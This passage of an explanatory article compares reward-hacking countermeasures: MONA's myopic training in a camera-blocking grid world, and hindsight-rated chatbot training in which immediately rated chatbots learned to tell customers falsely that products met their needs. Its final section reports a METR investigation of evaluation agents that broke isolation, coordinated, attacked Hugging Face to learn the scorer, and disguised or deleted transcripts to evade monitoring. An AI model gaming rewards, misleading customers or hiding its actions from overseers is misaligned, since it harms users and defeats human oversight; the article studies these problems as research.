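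Neither method fully prevented the single-step hack of returning memorized answers to the expected tests, though the hack was more common with full-horizon RL. The penalty for long code discouraged it.

An agent with an incentive to use a hack may not learn it in training. In another environment, which the paper reports only in an appendix, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected full-horizon RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored ways to do this, and some hid information about their limits in the size of their first bids. But they ended up bidding against each other up to their limits, just as they did under myopic training. The team suspects problems with the training setup. The three main environments were designed to make reward hacking visible, so they show that it can occur but don't measure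 how often it occurs in ordinary training.

### The camera task with perfect and noisy approval

The grid world made it possible to vary the optimization horizon and the quality of approval separately. The board is 4 by 4 squares with two boxes, an episode lasts at most 50 steps, and the agent loses 0.01 points per step. The main experiment used value iteration to compute the agent's best action for a given horizon, so the results don't depend on whether a neural network found the hack.

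The best policy under the intended reward pushes in one box and leaves the second alone. Farquhar and colleagues computed this policy and used the value of the next state under it as the approval. With this perfect approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box and did not block the camera. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera and push in both boxes.

This run amounts to a greedy one-step improvement over a demonstrator who would never complete the hack. The ideal policy never pushes in a second box, so its value is the same under the measured and intended rewards. The run corresponds to p = 0 in the simplified camera task. It shows that the update can preserve good behavior despite a faulty reward, but not how the update would treat a demonstrator who sometimes pushes in the second box.

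The experiment also leaves out cases where something else has already blocked the camera. The camera looks along the bottom row, and no box starts on the edge of the grid, so every episode begins with a clear view.

Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval for each state, which mostly made the agent less competent. As the errors grew, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task reliably, but even with large errors some horizons gave good performance without hacking. An agent with no approval also needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. However, it hacked less than an agent whose approval errors had a standard deviation of 0.9, nearly the value of a box, so very noisy approval can be worse than none.

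These errors were random and independent of the hack. A human who misunderstands the camera would make the same mistake in many states, and the noise experiment provides little evidence about such errors.

The team repeated the comparison with neural networks trained by PPO, averaging ten runs for each method, and found the same difference. They also started training from a policy that always hacked. Myopic training removed the hack in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behavior from scratch. This supports the claim that the method changes what training rewards and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the hack.

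### Learning the approval from examples

In practice nobody can compute the ideal policy, so approval would have to come from a learned model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports a first attempt. One simple classifier predicted the probability that an action belonged to an episode of intended behavior, and another predicted the probability of a hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

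| Approval in the camera task | Hacks | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None, full-horizon PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Perfect approval, myopic PPO | 0% | 99.9% |
| Best learned approval, myopic PPO | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from result files that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the published figures but do not come from an independent training run. The third row is a new result, in which the agent never hacked but also rarely completed the task.

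An agent that rarely pushes the first box in gives little evidence about safety, because it has few chances to push in a second. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. Longer training might have produced the intended behavior or brought back the hack.

Training the second classifier also required labeled examples of the hack, so someone had to know what the hack looks like, and MONA is supposed to work without that knowledge. A designer with such labels could simply subtract points for the hack. A harder and more relevant test would use a learned overseer that had seen only good and bad work in general, without examples of blocked cameras.

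### When the outcome corrects a misled rater

An experiment about advice provides evidence in favor of outcome-based judgments. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to help customers choose a product. The chatbot sees a table of three products with their prices and features. The customer can't see the features and has to ask. For example, she might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three has it.

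In ordinary training from human feedback, the customer rates the conversation when it ends. In hindsight simulation, she rates the service after a language model simulates her purchase and shows her whether the product meets her requirement. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as the customer in both cases and provided 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations for each task.

The measure of success is the customer's true utility. It is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product that lacks what she needs. If she buys a suitable product, her utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid.

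PPO training on immediate ratings raised the customer's satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but her true utility fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to say that products met her needs when they did not. With hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. With DPO, a method that learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons, true utility was −0.51 for immediate ratings and 0.18 for hindsight. The simulation didn't have to be very good, since PPO still reached a utility of 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much smaller model predicted the outcomes.

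Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of trained chatbots:

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people could hardly tell the two chatbots apart. Real people judged the finished chatbots, but a simulated customer gave the ratings used in training.

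In Liang and colleagues' explanation, the two ratings depend on different beliefs. An immediate rating is the utility a customer expects given what she believes after the conversation, and the chatbot can change those beliefs. A hindsight rating uses the simulator's beliefs about the products, which don't depend on the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve it by persuading her that a television has 8K resolution. The chatbot can still influence what she buys, but this improves the rating only if the purchase turns out well.

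They also prove that simulating further ahead brings the score closer to the customer's full long-run utility. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, cutting the simulation off after N steps changes a comparison by at most γ^(N+1)/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, this is about 3.1 points for 10 steps and 0.05 points for 50. This bound covers only the error from the cutoff, not errors in how the designers measure outcomes.

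### Why the two experiments disagree

The hindsight rating has much the same structure as the rollout in the loan task. In both, the system writes a text, someone else reads it and makes a decision, and the result of that decision determines the score. This scoring made the system more honest in the shop but made it discriminate in the loan task.

The difference comes from the source of the error. Liang and colleagues measured whether a product had the feature the customer needed, which is close to what she wanted, and the mistake was in her forecast. In the loan task, the outcome measure was wrong because the labels rewarded decisions based on nationality. An outcome-based score corrects for a rater's false beliefs about the world, but it also includes any error in how the outcome is measured.

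Changes to the setup could reverse both results. If the shop had counted every sale as a success, hindsight feedback would have rewarded the chatbot for lying to customers. If the rater had been able to read the product table, she could have given the false claim about 8K resolution a low rating before any purchase. Liang and colleagues compared a customer's judgments before and after she learned the outcome, so their results show the weakness of immediate approval from a rater who depends on the system for her facts. They provide less evidence about approval from a rater who can check those facts.

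Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight addresses sycophancy, where a system tells people what they want to hear. They class sycophancy as a single-step reward hack, which MONA does not claim to prevent. For future superhuman models, they consider it safer to base approval on judgments made without seeing outcomes and to address single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for checking the system's work.

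The classification fits the shop, where one misleading answer is enough to earn a high rating. But the reply depends on those tools. Liang and colleagues found that hindsight helped substantially with ordinary customers and current methods. Farquhar and colleagues did not test whether better oversight would achieve the same without outcomes. Their loan experiment supports the other half of the reply, since a hack appeared when an outcome supplied the approval.

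### From early 2025 to the Hugging Face incident

Farquhar and colleagues judged MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of their time, because developers could still expect to detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They recommended improving monitoring first. However, they expected monitoring to stop working as systems became more capable, and they warned that training against a monitor with full-horizon RL can teach a system to avoid detection.

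Agents have since gone to much greater lengths to cheat an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of OpenAI agents' hacking skills. During the test, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway.

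Some of the agents' work targeted the kind of monitoring that Farquhar and colleagues had recommended. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained an answer, so they looked for ways to alter or delete them. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of its commands, though only on a small scale. The incident makes it harder to assume that developers will always have reliable records of what a system did.

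None of this tests one-step improvement or MONA. The investigation covered the agents' behavior during an evaluation, not earlier incidents from training, and it didn't compare training methods. None of those methods neatly explains the agents' motives either. For example, some agents risked failing their own task by joining experiments to gain information for the others, which is not an obvious way to maximize one's own score. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether the misbehavior can be traced to specific RL training runs and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the causes.
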